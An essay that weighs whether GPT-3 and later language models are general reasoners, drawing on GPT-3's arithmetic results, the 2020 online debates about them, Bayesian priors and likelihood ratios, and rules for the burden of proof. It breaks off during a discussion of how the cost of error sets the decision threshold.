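# Are large language models general reasoners? Default priors and the burden of evidence

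## GPT-3, few-shot prompting and what a default hypothesis is

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI described it in May 2020 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Nobody had trained it specifically on arithmetic, yet it answered about four in five problems correctly when asked to add two whole numbers below 1,000. What should one assume a text predictor is doing when it gets such a sum right?

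It may be applying the rules of addition, in which case it might also be able to apply rules in subjects that rarely appear in its training text. Or it may be recalling and recombining what people have written, which includes many sums. Readers of the paper disagreed about which explanation to believe until there was evidence, and about who had to supply it. Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger and heavy user of the earlier model GPT-2, expressed doubt about the first explanation in a post from the same month, *GPT-3: a disappointing paper*: "If they think language models are fully general reasoners, why not highlight that?" A general reasoner here means a system that can solve problems in unfamiliar domains or formal systems by applying rules, and not only by recalling similar text.

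### From predicting text to answering questions

OpenAI's software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. The loss measures the model's error and equals −(log p₁ + … + log p_N)/N, where p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens that actually occurred. Using natural logarithms, the loss would be 0.69 if the model gave each of those tokens a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gave each a probability of one tenth.

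As Brown and colleagues point out, this objective weights every token equally, so the last digit of a sum counts as much as a comma. Still, a network that gets the digit right has a slightly lower loss than one that does not, so training pushes a little towards correct sums. Memorising answers and learning a working procedure for addition both lower the loss, and the objective does not dictate which of them the network learns.

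Scaling means making models larger and training them on more data with more computation. Researchers at OpenAI had earlier found that the loss falls smoothly as computation grows, roughly following a power law in which each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by the same factor. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found that the curve continued for another two orders of magnitude of computation with at most a slight departure. This trend in the loss alone is not enough to predict which particular skills a larger model will have.

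Before GPT-3, researchers usually taught such a network a skill by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of one task. The GPT-3 team instead wrote the task into the model's input, called the prompt, and let the model continue the text. In zero-shot prompting, the input holds only an instruction. In few-shot prompting, it also holds solved examples, typically between 10 and 100, as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 can take in at once. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) groups these methods under the name in-context learning. They leave the model's parameters unchanged, so the model can use the examples only while processing that prompt and keeps nothing from them afterwards.

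Brown and colleagues were unsure whether to call this "learning", and list as a limitation that they cannot tell whether GPT-3 picks up a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. They describe a spectrum between the two, and suggest that unscrambling words and using invented words are closer to being learned from the examples, while translation must come from training. They do not say where arithmetic falls on this spectrum.

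### The arithmetic test

Brown and colleagues wrote ten kinds of problem as questions in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", and generated 2,000 random instances of each. An answer counted only if it was exactly right. In the few-shot condition, the prompt contained 50 solved problems of the same kind before the one to be answered. The scores below are percentages for the full-sized model, taken from *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

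| Problem | No solved examples | 50 solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 76.9 | 100.0 |
| 2-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 98.9 |
| 3-digit addition | 34.2 | 80.4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 94.2 |
| 4-digit addition | 4.0 | 25.5 |
| 4-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 26.8 |
| 5-digit addition | 0.65 | 9.3 |
| 5-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 9.9 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 29.2 |
| Three 1-digit numbers, two operations | 9.75 | 21.3 |

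Accuracy depended heavily on model size. With 50 examples, the 13-billion-parameter model got 55.5% of two-digit additions and 8.4% of three-digit additions right, while the full GPT-3, which is thirteen times larger, got 100% and 80.4%. Even with no examples, the full GPT-3 did better than any smaller model with 50. So although the loss fell smoothly, three-digit addition went from rarely correct to mostly correct between one model size and the next.

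The examples helped too, but unevenly. On three-digit addition, one example raised the full model's accuracy from 34.2% to 65.5%, and forty-nine more added about fifteen points. On two-digit addition, it reached 99.6% with a single example. The 13-billion-parameter model did worse on two-digit addition with fifty examples (55.5%) than with one (73.0%), which we wouldn't expect if it were learning to add from the examples.

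GPT-3 may have seen these sums in training. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, and a model of this size could plausibly store all the answers, so its perfect score on two-digit addition is weak evidence that it can compute them. There are a million pairs below 1,000, so Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit problems, with the sum written either with plus and equals signs or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They also noticed that the model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1. They took this as a sign that it was attempting the computation, since recalling memorised answers would be unlikely to produce that particular error.

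The search rules out the simplest explanation, that GPT-3 had memorized the sums whole. Seventeen matches cannot account for some 1,600 correct additions, even allowing for sums in columns or tables that the search would have missed. But the search looked only for whole sums. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, reports that their accuracy in arithmetic correlates strongly with how often the inputs appear in text corpora. A procedure that applied to all numbers alike would show that pattern only weakly, if at all.

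A well-known example supports the same conclusion. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) reports that GPT-3 correctly answered 99999999 when asked for 12345678 + 87654321. When the last digit of the second number was removed, GPT-3 gave the same answer, although the correct one was 21111110. The paper speculates that the first sum is common on the internet and the second is not, and that GPT-3 remembers examples and cannot calculate. One pair of sums is weak evidence for that claim. Eight digits is also far beyond the range in which GPT-3 did well on random numbers, so it may have some limited ability to compute and rely on recall only when a sum exceeds that ability.

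The decline with length is more informative, I would suggest to anyone inclined towards either story, than any single score.

If GPT-3 added column by column with a fixed chance of error in each column, its score of 80.4% on three-digit sums would imply about 93% accuracy per column and about 70% accuracy on five-digit sums. It actually got 9.3% of five-digit sums right, so it was not applying one procedure equally well at every length. The input may be part of the problem. *Language Model Behavior* notes that the tokeniser splits large numbers into unpredictable pieces, which would hamper even a system that had learned the rule.

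Addition is among the most familiar formal systems in written text. However GPT-3 managed it, success at addition is relevant to only half of the definition of a general reasoner, applying rules. It provides almost no evidence about the other half, which concerns unfamiliar domains.

### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about whether language models "really reason" often fail to distinguish three claims. The first is that GPT-3, released in 2020, was a general reasoner. The second is that next-token prediction, the method used to train GPT-3, would eventually produce a general reasoner given more parameters, data and computation. The third is that today's systems are general reasoners.

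If GPT-3 was already a general reasoner, then the training recipe had already worked. But someone could think GPT-3 was a clever recombiner of text and still expect a model a hundred times larger to reason. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that several workshop participants expected the gains from scale to continue in models much larger than GPT-3, with ever better few-shot learning of new skills. They could forecast this without taking a view on how GPT-3 handled three-digit sums.

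The claim about today's systems is a separate one, because developers now train them differently. They commonly take a base model, trained only to predict text as GPT-3 was, and use reinforcement learning to train it to write out long working before it answers. If these reasoning models turn out to be general reasoners, the cause might be scale or the additional training, and we won't be able to tell which from their scores alone. Brown and colleagues distinguished between the two in the paper that made the case for scale. They wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits", and named reinforcement learning as one of the things that might have to be added.

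A proof by a 2026 model does not show that GPT-3 could reason, and GPT-3's failures on five-digit sums are not evidence that current systems cannot reason.

### Priors, odds and likelihood ratios

A prior is the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before seeing the evidence in question. To see what evidence does to it, it is easier to work in odds, the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 60% is odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if its rival is, and the rule for revising a belief is a multiplication:

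odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

In a comment on Nostalgebraist's post, one reader wrote that the GPT-3 paper had moved them from 60% to 90% on whether language models can be scaled up. Their odds rose from 1.5 to 9, which implies a likelihood ratio of 6. They had half expected some hidden catch to stop the trend, and it had not appeared. Another commenter went from under 30% to over 60% that scaling current techniques would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Those odds rose from below 0.43 to above 1.5, which implies a ratio of at least 3.5. This reader cited the sudden jumps between model sizes and what looked like reasoning outside language. Repeated failures to get GPT-2 to do basic arithmetic had kept their earlier figure low, so their prior already reflected evidence from an older model.

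The two readers were answering different questions, so the 6 and the 3.5 don't show which of them was more impressed. The claim that larger models would keep improving is a modest one about a trend, and even Nostalgebraist, who thought the paper disappointing, agreed that existing trends had continued up to 175 billion parameters. The claim about superintelligence goes far beyond that trend. The size of an update depends heavily on the proposition, since the same paper moved the first reader only from 20% to 30% on whether transformative AI was less than five years away, a ratio of about 1.7. Neither reader gave a figure for whether GPT-3 was a general reasoner.

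These ratios also describe how far people changed their views, which may differ from how far the evidence should have changed them. Working out the latter requires estimating how probable the result would have been under each hypothesis, and this depends heavily on the rival hypothesis. Correct three-digit sums are very improbable if the rival is that the model looks up whole sums from its training text. They are much less surprising if the rival is that it combines memorised fragments and partial procedures, so the same scores give a much smaller ratio against that rival. The ratios from the ten arithmetic tests also can't be multiplied together as if each test were independent evidence, since whatever explains one result probably explains most of the others.

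Two people can agree on the strength of the evidence and still reach different conclusions because they started with different priors. Suppose both accept a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of GPT-3 being a general reasoner. The one who began at 50% ends at 86%, while the one who began at 5% ends at 24% and still thinks that GPT-3 probably is not a general reasoner. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise the sceptic's probability to about 65%.

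A default hypothesis is the one a person holds or acts on until evidence persuades them otherwise. It usually has a high prior, but not always. Someone might think it 60% likely that GPT-3 computes its sums and still check every answer by hand, because an unnoticed error would be worse than the extra work. In practice, their default is that GPT-3 recalls memorized answers, even though they think computation is more likely. When people in 2020 argued over what to assume about GPT-3, some were arguing about the probability and others about what to act on in the meantime.

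## The 2020 arguments over the right prior for GPT-3

Correct sums are weak evidence that GPT-3 was a general reasoner, because a model that had learned only arithmetic would get them right too. When two hypotheses make a result about equally probable, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Commenters on *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* therefore soon turned from the scores to the prior. One commenter thought the whole disagreement was about how hard general reasoning is to develop.

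### Two explanations of the arithmetic

Nostalgebraist granted, for the sake of argument, that GPT-3 was working out sums rather than recalling them from a memorised table. It could do this in two ways. With learned arithmetic, it would apply an internal model of ordinary arithmetic, much as a person would, having developed that model from seeing many related numbers in its training text. With rule inference, it would use a generic ability to handle abstract systems, including arithmetic, to infer from the solved examples in the prompt what the symbols mean. It could then do the same for an invented arithmetic in which the plus sign meant something else. Nostalgebraist thought GPT-3 was probably doing some of each.

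The examples in the prompt should hardly matter if GPT-3 has only learned arithmetic, since it would already treat the plus sign as addition, but they matter a lot if it infers rules, because they show which of all the possible formal systems applies. Only rule inference would make GPT-3 a general reasoner, and Nostalgebraist called that possibility "wild" for a language model.

The scores without examples are hard to explain by rule inference alone. With no solved sums in the prompt, GPT-3 had nothing to infer a formal system from, but it still got most two-digit additions right. Adding one solved sum nearly doubled the three-digit score, though a single example could not teach addition to a system that had never learned it. Much of the ability must have come from the training text.

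Some commenters drew the opposite conclusion from the same jump. One was almost certain that GPT-3 inferred rules. Its parameters do not change while it processes a prompt, the commenter argued, so any improvement must happen during that processing. The parameters are indeed fixed, but the examples may only show the model which task the user wants. The same blogger, writing as nost (2021), made this point about translation in *larger language models may disappoint you*. A model cannot learn French from 100 paired sentences, so if they improve its translations, it must have learned French already.

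Another commenter questioned whether GPT-3 was doing much computation at all. Brown and colleagues had taken its failures to carry a 1 as a sign that it was attempting the calculation. But a model that had memorised the hundred sums of two single digits and applied them column by column would make the same mistake. Two random digits add up to 9 or less 55% of the time, so a model that never carried would get about 30% of three-digit sums right (0.55 × 0.55). GPT-3 got 80.4% right with fifty examples, so it must have handled at least 72% of the sums that need a carry. It therefore had more than the single-digit table, though this result is still compatible with learned arithmetic.

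### Why Nostalgebraist gave rule inference a low prior

Part of Nostalgebraist's case was indirect. It drew on OpenAI's silence on the subject and on other researchers' earlier tests of abstract reasoning in transformers, the type of neural network to which GPT-3 belongs. Those tests were cleaner because they avoided natural language. Nostalgebraist also saw few reasons in advance to expect a model specialised in language to become good at abstract systems, and some reasons to expect subtle forms of memorisation that OpenAI's search of the training text would miss.

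The best-known part of the post is the question of what GPT-3 could learn from the fiftieth solved problem in a prompt that it had not learned from the first forty-nine. The only rules left to exclude would be contrived ones, such as ordinary addition in which "52" means 37.

The fiftieth example does little to distinguish real addition from the perverse rule. If the two numbers in a sum are random and below 100, neither of them is 52 in about 98% of cases. Leaving aside the few sums whose answer is 52, each correct ordinary sum is about 1.02 (1/0.98) times as probable under real addition as under the perverse rule. All fifty examples together multiply the odds by only about 2.7. A single example would favor real addition by a factor of about 200 over a rule that produced a random answer between 0 and 198. The examples quickly exclude rules that differ a lot from addition but are only weak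 evidence against rules that differ slightly, which a sensible reasoner would have thought very improbable from the start.

This is a good criticism of the experiment, but it is weaker evidence against rule inference than it may seem. A system that could infer rules would also have settled on addition after a few examples, so both explanations predict that later examples add nothing about the rules. The forty-nine further examples did raise GPT-3's score on three-digit sums by about fifteen points, but probably not by teaching it what the plus sign means, so people were wrong to cite such gains as evidence of rule inference.

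Nostalgebraist's low prior also rested on experience with GPT-2. By then the blogger had fine-tuned it on at least eleven collections of text and used it to run a Tumblr bot that had published more than 5,000 posts. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in four sizes, from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and certain failures persisted in all four. Nostalgebraist expected GPT-3 to be the same "character" with more polished output.

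That is a real track record, but it covers a thirteenfold range of sizes, and GPT-3 is about 117 times larger than the largest GPT-2. Reviewing the post later, Nostalgebraist still believed that scaled-up transformers are fundamentally like smaller ones, but admitted stating this too confidently and mistaking it for a consensus.

### Whether general reasoning is the simpler hypothesis

A commenter replied that general reasoning was the simplest explanation of everything GPT-3 could do. This one ability would explain the model's arithmetic, its success with analogy questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, and its use of invented words. In one test of invented words, the prompt defined doing a "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote one about a little sister who got excited during a game of tag. OpenAI reported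 six successes in six attempts at this kind of task. Recall of memorised text does not explain these results. The commenter thought it took more assumptions to suppose that GPT-3 had picked up some mathematics and some skill with words, but no general ability.

Nostalgebraist answered that rule inference concerns formal systems unrelated to English, so the analogies and invented words were irrelevant, although unscrambling letters might be relevant. The commenter doubted that the distinction was important. It is important for the invented word "farduddle", because the grammar around the word is ordinary English, and a model that has learned how English nouns behave can place a new one correctly. This takes more than recall, but less than working in an unfamiliar domain would.

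The larger difficulty is the word "simpler", which can measure at least two things.

It may mean the number of separate assumptions an observer has to make. The sceptic can then do just as well by supposing that a network trained on varied text learns whatever skills the text exercises often enough. This single assumption covers arithmetic, analogies and new words. It also covers the finding in *Language Model Behavior* that models are more accurate at arithmetic when the numbers appear more often in text, which we would not expect from general reasoning.

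"Simpler" may also mean taking up less room in the network. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by GPT-3, Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer on AI, treats a large network as a collection of many smaller competing sub-models. Gwern guesses that a network can store tens of thousands of memorised sums in the space that a real procedure for addition would occupy. Memorising is therefore simpler for a small range of numbers, and the network also learns it faster. But the memorised sums take up more space as the range grows, while the procedure stays the same size. With enough data, the smallest sub-model that predicts the sums correctly is one that adds.

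The same reasoning extends from sums to skills. Suppose a network needs c parameters for each separate skill. Alternatively, it could spend G parameters on a general mechanism and a further s, smaller than c, on fitting that mechanism to each task. For n tasks the separate skills take up nc parameters and the general mechanism takes up G + ns. The general mechanism is smaller once

n > G/(c − s)

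Here n is the number of tasks in the training text, which is enormous, rather than the three successes the commenter listed. This supports the commenter's conclusion more strongly than the commenter's own argument did. Gwern therefore thought that GPT-3 was large enough to find generic procedures but GPT-2 was not.

But nobody in 2020 had an estimate of G, c or s, so nobody could say whether GPT-3's training had passed the threshold. Training also does not always find the smallest solution. In Gwern's own account, the network learns shallow solutions first and abandons them only under pressure. A network with 175 billion parameters also has room for many separate skills.

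A general hypothesis is also easier to contradict, because it makes predictions about more tasks. If GPT-3 could reason in general, it should have scored higher than 9.3% on five-digit addition. A defender can blame the way the tokeniser splits long numbers, and may well be right, but each such explanation adds an assumption, and the hypothesis was attractive mainly because it needed so few.

### How hard reasoning is to develop

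The same commenter also argued that our prior, before looking at the evidence, should be that general reasoning is about as hard to build as image recognition, fine motor control, chess or writing fan fiction about *The Lord of the Rings*. The commenter counted two of these four as successes for GPT-3's architecture and said that nobody had yet applied it to the other two, so it would not be crazy to expect success at reasoning as well. The commenter thought people assume reasoning must be the hardest ability to build because human-level AI needs it and seems far away, but the most useful abilities are not necessarily the hardest.

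The first half of this argument is right, because usefulness does not imply difficulty. Anyone whose low prior rested only on the importance of reasoning should have raised it. The second half depends on which cases are listed. Statisticians call such a list a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to the new one that their success rate can serve as a starting estimate. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to turn a short record into a probability, estimates the chance of the next success as (successes + 1)/(trials + 2). Two successes in two trials give 75%. Someone who shared Nostalgebraist's opinion of GPT-2 might instead count its four sizes as four failed attempts at general reasoning, which gives one in six.

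Neither figure is very reliable, because four sizes of one model are hardly independent trials and the commenter chose the four abilities by hand. Still, they show that the choice of reference class can determine the answer before anyone considers the evidence.

GPT-2 is a better reference class than the commenter's list for judging what GPT-3 had learned, because it is more similar to GPT-3, though it was also much smaller. The abilities on the list all come with plentiful examples or a clear score, which neural networks learn from, whereas general reasoning, as defined here, is the ability to cope where examples are scarce. The list also draws on other transformers. One trained on images is a separate network with its own parameters, so its success shows that the architecture can learn many things, but not what GPT-3 had learned from text.

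In another forum discussion of GPT-3, a commenter suggested that the long time evolution took to produce human-like intelligence is weak evidence of how hard it is to produce in machines. Language is of no use to the first speaker until there are listeners, and a talent for technology brings little benefit before there is a technological society. Evolution had to get past these obstacles, whereas a language model starts with the writing of a society that already has language and technology. If the commenter is right, the slowness of evolution is a poor reason for a low prior.

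### dxu's objection about preferential treatment

The commenter dxu accused Nostalgebraist of having picked a default without arguing for it. Nostalgebraist had said that GPT-3's few-shot scores on many language tasks were levelling off, and that they seemed unlikely to catch up with those of fine-tuned models. According to dxu, two hypotheses fit such a plateau. The architecture might be fundamentally unsuited to these tasks, so that larger models would barely improve. Or 175 billion parameters might be too few, and performance would jump at some larger size, much as water abruptly freezes when it gets cold enough. Nostalgebraist was taking the first for granted, and dxu saw "no reason to give this hypothesis preferential treatment". (They also disagreed about whether the plots showed such jumps already; Nostalgebraist saw mostly noise.)

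The complaint is partly fair. If both hypotheses predict a plateau up to the present size, the plateau cannot favour either of them. But it does not follow that they are equally probable, and the hypothesis of a later jump is weak because it does not specify when the jump will happen.

Suppose someone gives the hypothesis even odds and thinks the jump is equally likely to come in any of the next ten tenfold increases in size. The chance of seeing it in the next increase is 5%, and if it does not come, the probability of the hypothesis falls only from 50% to about 47%. The hypothesis may still be true, but under equal treatment, most of the evidence anyone was likely to collect could barely lower its probability.

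Nostalgebraist had pointed out that a skill as basic as arithmetic appeared only at very large scale, and unreliably even then. In reply, dxu argued that this result favoured general reasoning, because sums are basic for people but evidently unnatural for transformers, so a transformer that learns them at all gives strong evidence that it can generalise. Though dxu is right to warn against grading a model on a human scale of difficulty, the conclusion is too strong. Gwern's account of competing sub-models also predicts a late and fairly sudden improvement, when a procedure for addition displaces the remembered sums, so a model that had learned arithmetic and nothing more general would show the same pattern.

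The most useful part of dxu's criticism was a request for predictions, because a reader who calls a result unsurprising should be able to say what they would have expected beforehand. Nostalgebraist replied that they would have predicted better language modelling, similar gains on other tasks, and a continuing lead for fine-tuned models. These forecasts are reasonable, and GPT-3 met them, but none concerns whether a model of that size could reason, so they cannot show that Nostalgebraist's prior on that question was good.

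### The comparison with Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else. People had once thought that a machine that good at chess would have to be generally intelligent. A participant in the second forum discussion compared GPT-3 with Deep Blue and with AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go. Each system had become very good at a task, arguably without being able to reason, which suggests that training for a task is not enough to produce general intelligence. The participant called the evidence from GPT-3 significantly weaker than the evidence from the board games.

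The comparison with Deep Blue assumes its conclusion if it is used to argue that GPT-3 does not reason. We know that Deep Blue could not reason outside chess because we know how its engineers built it. Nobody had comparable knowledge of GPT-3, and whether it could reason was the question in dispute.

The chess comparison works better as a warning about likelihood ratios. Before Deep Blue, most people would have thought a machine very unlikely to play superb chess without general intelligence, so they would have treated such play as strong evidence of general intelligence. They were wrong about that probability, and readers impressed by GPT-3's fluent prose could have been making the same mistake.

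The comparison with chess is limited, however, because chess is a small domain fully defined by its rules, whereas people write about everything they reason about, including mathematics, law and chess. The loss was also still falling with scale at 175 billion parameters, so GPT-3 had not reached the limit of its task. Its success therefore shows at most that a system can predict text as well as GPT-3 does without reasoning, and predicting text better might still require reasoning.

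The participants also disagreed about what a failure to reason would mean. The participant who made the comparison argued that if a powerful network learns to predict text without learning to reason, then predicting text must not require much reasoning. Another attributed the failure to the network, and expected a different architecture with a different learning method to become generally intelligent on exactly the same text. A third thought the task was the more likely explanation but was unwilling to claim that larger transformers would never reason.

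### The argument from prediction

The enthusiasts had a more ambitious argument, which starts from the training objective and owes little to GPT-3's test results. nost, who does not share the conclusion, restates it in four steps:

1. The loss will keep falling as developers add computation and data. This takes no new ideas, so somebody will do it.
2. The loss may fall all the way to the entropy of text, which is the error that remains once a model has captured every pattern there is. It may also stop earlier, at patterns too hard for the models. There was little evidence either way.
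3. A model that captured every pattern would need a large share of all human abilities. To predict a textbook on an advanced branch of geometry, it would have to be able to write one. To predict a debate between leading economists, it would have to come up with their arguments.
4. The abilities arrive fast enough, as the loss falls, for affordable increases in scale to make models noticeably more intelligent.

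Gwern quantifies the third step using prediction error, measured in bits per character. A model that gives the correct character a probability of one half has an error of one bit. A model that guesses at random among the 256 possible values of a byte has an error of 8 bits. Learning how common each letter is reduces the error to about 5 bits, and learning words and punctuation reduces it to between 3 and 4. The model's sentences begin to make sense at around 2 bits.

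As a language model learns more interesting abilities, each one reduces its loss by a smaller amount. A model that always matched "he" and "she" to the right names would have a loss less than 0.02 bits lower than one that chose at random. Keeping track of whether a character is alive or dead would reduce the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. Most of what we would call understanding therefore comes with the last small reductions in loss.

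Gwern had found this argument logically impeccable but never convincing, because it felt like a magic trick. Computer scientists know of several algorithms that could solve every problem in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe. Text prediction might have been similarly impractical, requiring more text than exists, models larger by 100 orders of magnitude, or an architecture nobody had invented. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because it appeared to have improved so much over GPT-2 through scale alone.

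As nost points out, the argument in its usual form therefore rests on its fourth step, which rests on one comparison between two models. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 had roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what a further cut of about 30% would bring. The estimate of a halving is mistaken because it mixes units. The GPT-2 figure uses base-2 logarithms and the GPT-3 figure uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so GPT-3 reduced it by a quarter. This makes Gwern's question easier to answer in one respect, because the next cut, which on the trend would take a thousand times more computation, would be about as large as the last one. The answer therefore depends on what the last cut brought.

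On that point nost disagreed with the enthusiasts. Larger models get better both at guessing what the writer of a prompt wants and at doing it, so a rising score could reflect either. On most tasks, GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well as a fine-tuned version of BERT-Large, a Google model 500 times smaller. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its scores showed, or the extra size had added little.

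There was also a theoretical reason to expect little. Raising the probability of the correct token from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces the loss exactly as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1. Training therefore rewards a network for becoming slightly less bad at everything, and new capacity goes disproportionately to whatever it does worst. For this reason, nost expected larger models to make the same kinds of mistake less often, without acquiring new kinds of ability. When drafting the essay in July 2021, nost knew of only one exception, GPT-3's arithmetic. In a note added that November, nost conceded that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, included other sudden improvements at around 100 billion parameters. These results weaken the case against the fourth step but don't establish that step.

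Someone can accept the first three steps without taking a view about GPT-3. The steps describe a limit, which constrains a model only once the model is close to it. If an ability lowers the loss by some amount, a model can lack that ability entirely as long as its loss is above the limit by more than that amount. Suppose that each subtle ability lowers the loss by a ten-thousandth of a bit per character and that these savings add up. A model 0.1 bits per character above the limit could then still lack 1,000 of them, and the loss alone would not show whether general reasoning was among them.

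The limit does bear on one of Nostalgebraist's reasons for a low prior. In the 2020 post, Nostalgebraist saw few reasons in advance to expect a language model to develop abstract reasoning. The third step gives one, because a model that could reason would predict some text better, and training would reward it for that. This is a good reason to take seriously the possibility that some future text predictor will reason, but a much weaker reason to think that GPT-3 already did.

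## Which side owes the evidence

Readers of the GPT-3 paper who disagreed about a prior often argued about who had to produce evidence. One commenter on Nostalgebraist's post asked for evidence against general reasoning, in the form of an answer that GPT-3 obviously would not give if it had "a shred of general reasoning ability". Nostalgebraist was waiting for evidence in favour, so each of them held a view that would stand by default if no more evidence was offered.

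The burden of evidence falls on whichever side loses if neither side argues its case. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, take an example from the legal scholar J. H. Wigmore. One man wants an investor to put money into his property, and a second man opposes it. The investor will pay only if he is convinced that the property is profitable. If neither man speaks, the investor keeps his money and the second man gets what he wanted, so the burden is on the first. Wigmore called this burden the risk of nonpersuasion.

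Wigmore's investor has to do something with his money, and a criminal court has to convict or acquit, but a reader of the GPT-3 paper can stay 30% confident. For this reason, Hahn and Oaksford, two psychologists who study argument, objected that scholars had borrowed the burden of proof from law too hastily. In ordinary discussion, people often want only to become more or less confident of something, and their confidence need not pass any threshold. Walton and Macagno replied that everyday arguments also have an issue to settle, which determines what each party has to show.

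Part of this disagreement goes away once we separate having evidence from supplying it. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* (Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster, 2012) makes this distinction and compares evidence to a visa, which a foreigner needs in order to be in the United States but only sometimes has to show.

If the only aim is to find the truth, both sides need equally good evidence for what they believe. Anything that adds ten points to the probability that GPT-3 reasons takes the same amount from the probability that it does not, so neither belief can require a stricter standard. The view that nobody should take a side yet also needs grounds. One side may still have a greater duty to supply evidence to others, because a discussion goes faster when people do not have to defend what everyone accepts.

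### Whoever makes the claim

The most familiar rule, that whoever makes a claim must support it, works when only one side makes a claim. Walton and Macagno call this a dissent. One party defends a thesis, the other only doubts it, and the doubter wins if the thesis remains unproved. In a dispute, the parties defend opposite theses, so each must support its own.

Nostalgebraist's doubt that GPT-3 infers rules was a dissent, but Nostalgebraist also predicted that people would always prefer fine-tuning to few-shot prompting as a practical tool, which is a claim about the future and needs support. The commenter who was almost certain that GPT-3 inferred rules owed evidence too, and so did anyone who said that it only recalled text. Even the negative statement that GPT-3 cannot reason needs evidence, because it is a claim about how the model works.

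According to *A Pracmatic View Of The Burden Of Proof* (2002), once each side has challenged the other, the remaining question is who should defend their view first. The answer determines the order of the conversation, but it doesn't settle what a reader should believe if neither side defends its view.

The rule also rewards people for claiming little. Brown and colleagues did not claim to know whether GPT-3 learned from the examples in its prompt, so they did not have to show that it was a general reasoner, although many readers took their paper as evidence that it was.

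### Null hypotheses and improbable views

In statistics, the null hypothesis is the assumption that a researcher tries to reject, usually that some effect does not exist. The researcher rejects it if results at least as extreme as those observed would have a low enough probability, often below 5%, if it were true. It seems natural to make "GPT-3 cannot reason" the null hypothesis and expect people who think it can reason to provide the evidence against it.

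A null hypothesis has to predict a result before it can be tested. If GPT-3 guessed at random, it would get almost no three-digit sums right, so its scores refute that hypothesis, but nobody believed it. The hypothesis that GPT-3 recalls and recombines text does not predict any particular score, so the scores cannot test it.

A researcher could also start from the opposite null hypothesis, that GPT-3 adds as well as a twelve-year-old, and the sceptics would then need evidence to reject it. Who bears the burden depends on which null hypothesis the researcher chooses, and that choice isn't determined by statistics. dxu raised this kind of objection when complaining that Nostalgebraist favoured one explanation of the plateau.

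Researchers must also choose how strict a threshold of evidence to set. A false positive would credit GPT-3 with an ability it lacks, and a false negative would miss one it has. Douglas (2000) explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that a stricter threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and that only a better test reduces both. The usual thresholds are conventions. McBurney and Parsons (2001) argue that they may suit science, but that using them for every decision about environmental risk is not necessarily rational.

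Another rule places the burden on whoever holds the less probable view. Aijaz and colleagues point out that someone who says dinosaurs are extinct does not normally need to produce evidence, while someone who denies it should. The rule is sensible in that case because almost everyone agrees about dinosaurs. With GPT-3, people disagreed about which view was more probable, so each side could use the rule against the other.

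Someone who already has a prior does not need this rule. A reader who starts at 5% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 361 to reach 95%, while one who starts at 50% needs a ratio of only 19. The improbable view already needs stronger evidence because of its low prior, so a sceptic who also demands an especially strict standard of proof is counting that prior twice.

### The cost of being wrong

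The last rule puts the burden of evidence on the side whose error would do more harm. Its best-known defence is Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Rudner argues that no amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that how much evidence is enough should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

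Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that how serious it is to be wrong about a hypothesis depends on the decision it is used for. The hypothesis "This vaccine is free from active polio virus" does not specify who will receive the vaccine, and the same evidence might justify giving it to pet monkeys but not to children. A general scientific law is relevant to many decisions in which errors have different consequences, so Jeffrey suggested that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them.

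Rudner had anticipated this suggestion. He argued that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that this probability is the right one, which again requires a value judgment. I think Jeffrey has the better argument, because a person can be 70% confident of rain without having accepted a second hypothesis about the number 70.

"GPT-3 can reason" resembles the vaccine hypothesis, because people make very different decisions that depend on it. Let p be the probability that a model is a general reasoner, a the cost of treating it as one if it is not, and b the cost of treating it as a non-reasoner if it is one. Acting as though it reasons has an expected cost of (1 − p)a, and acting as though it does not has an expected cost of pb. Treating it as a reasoner is therefore the cheaper choice when

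p > a/(a + b)

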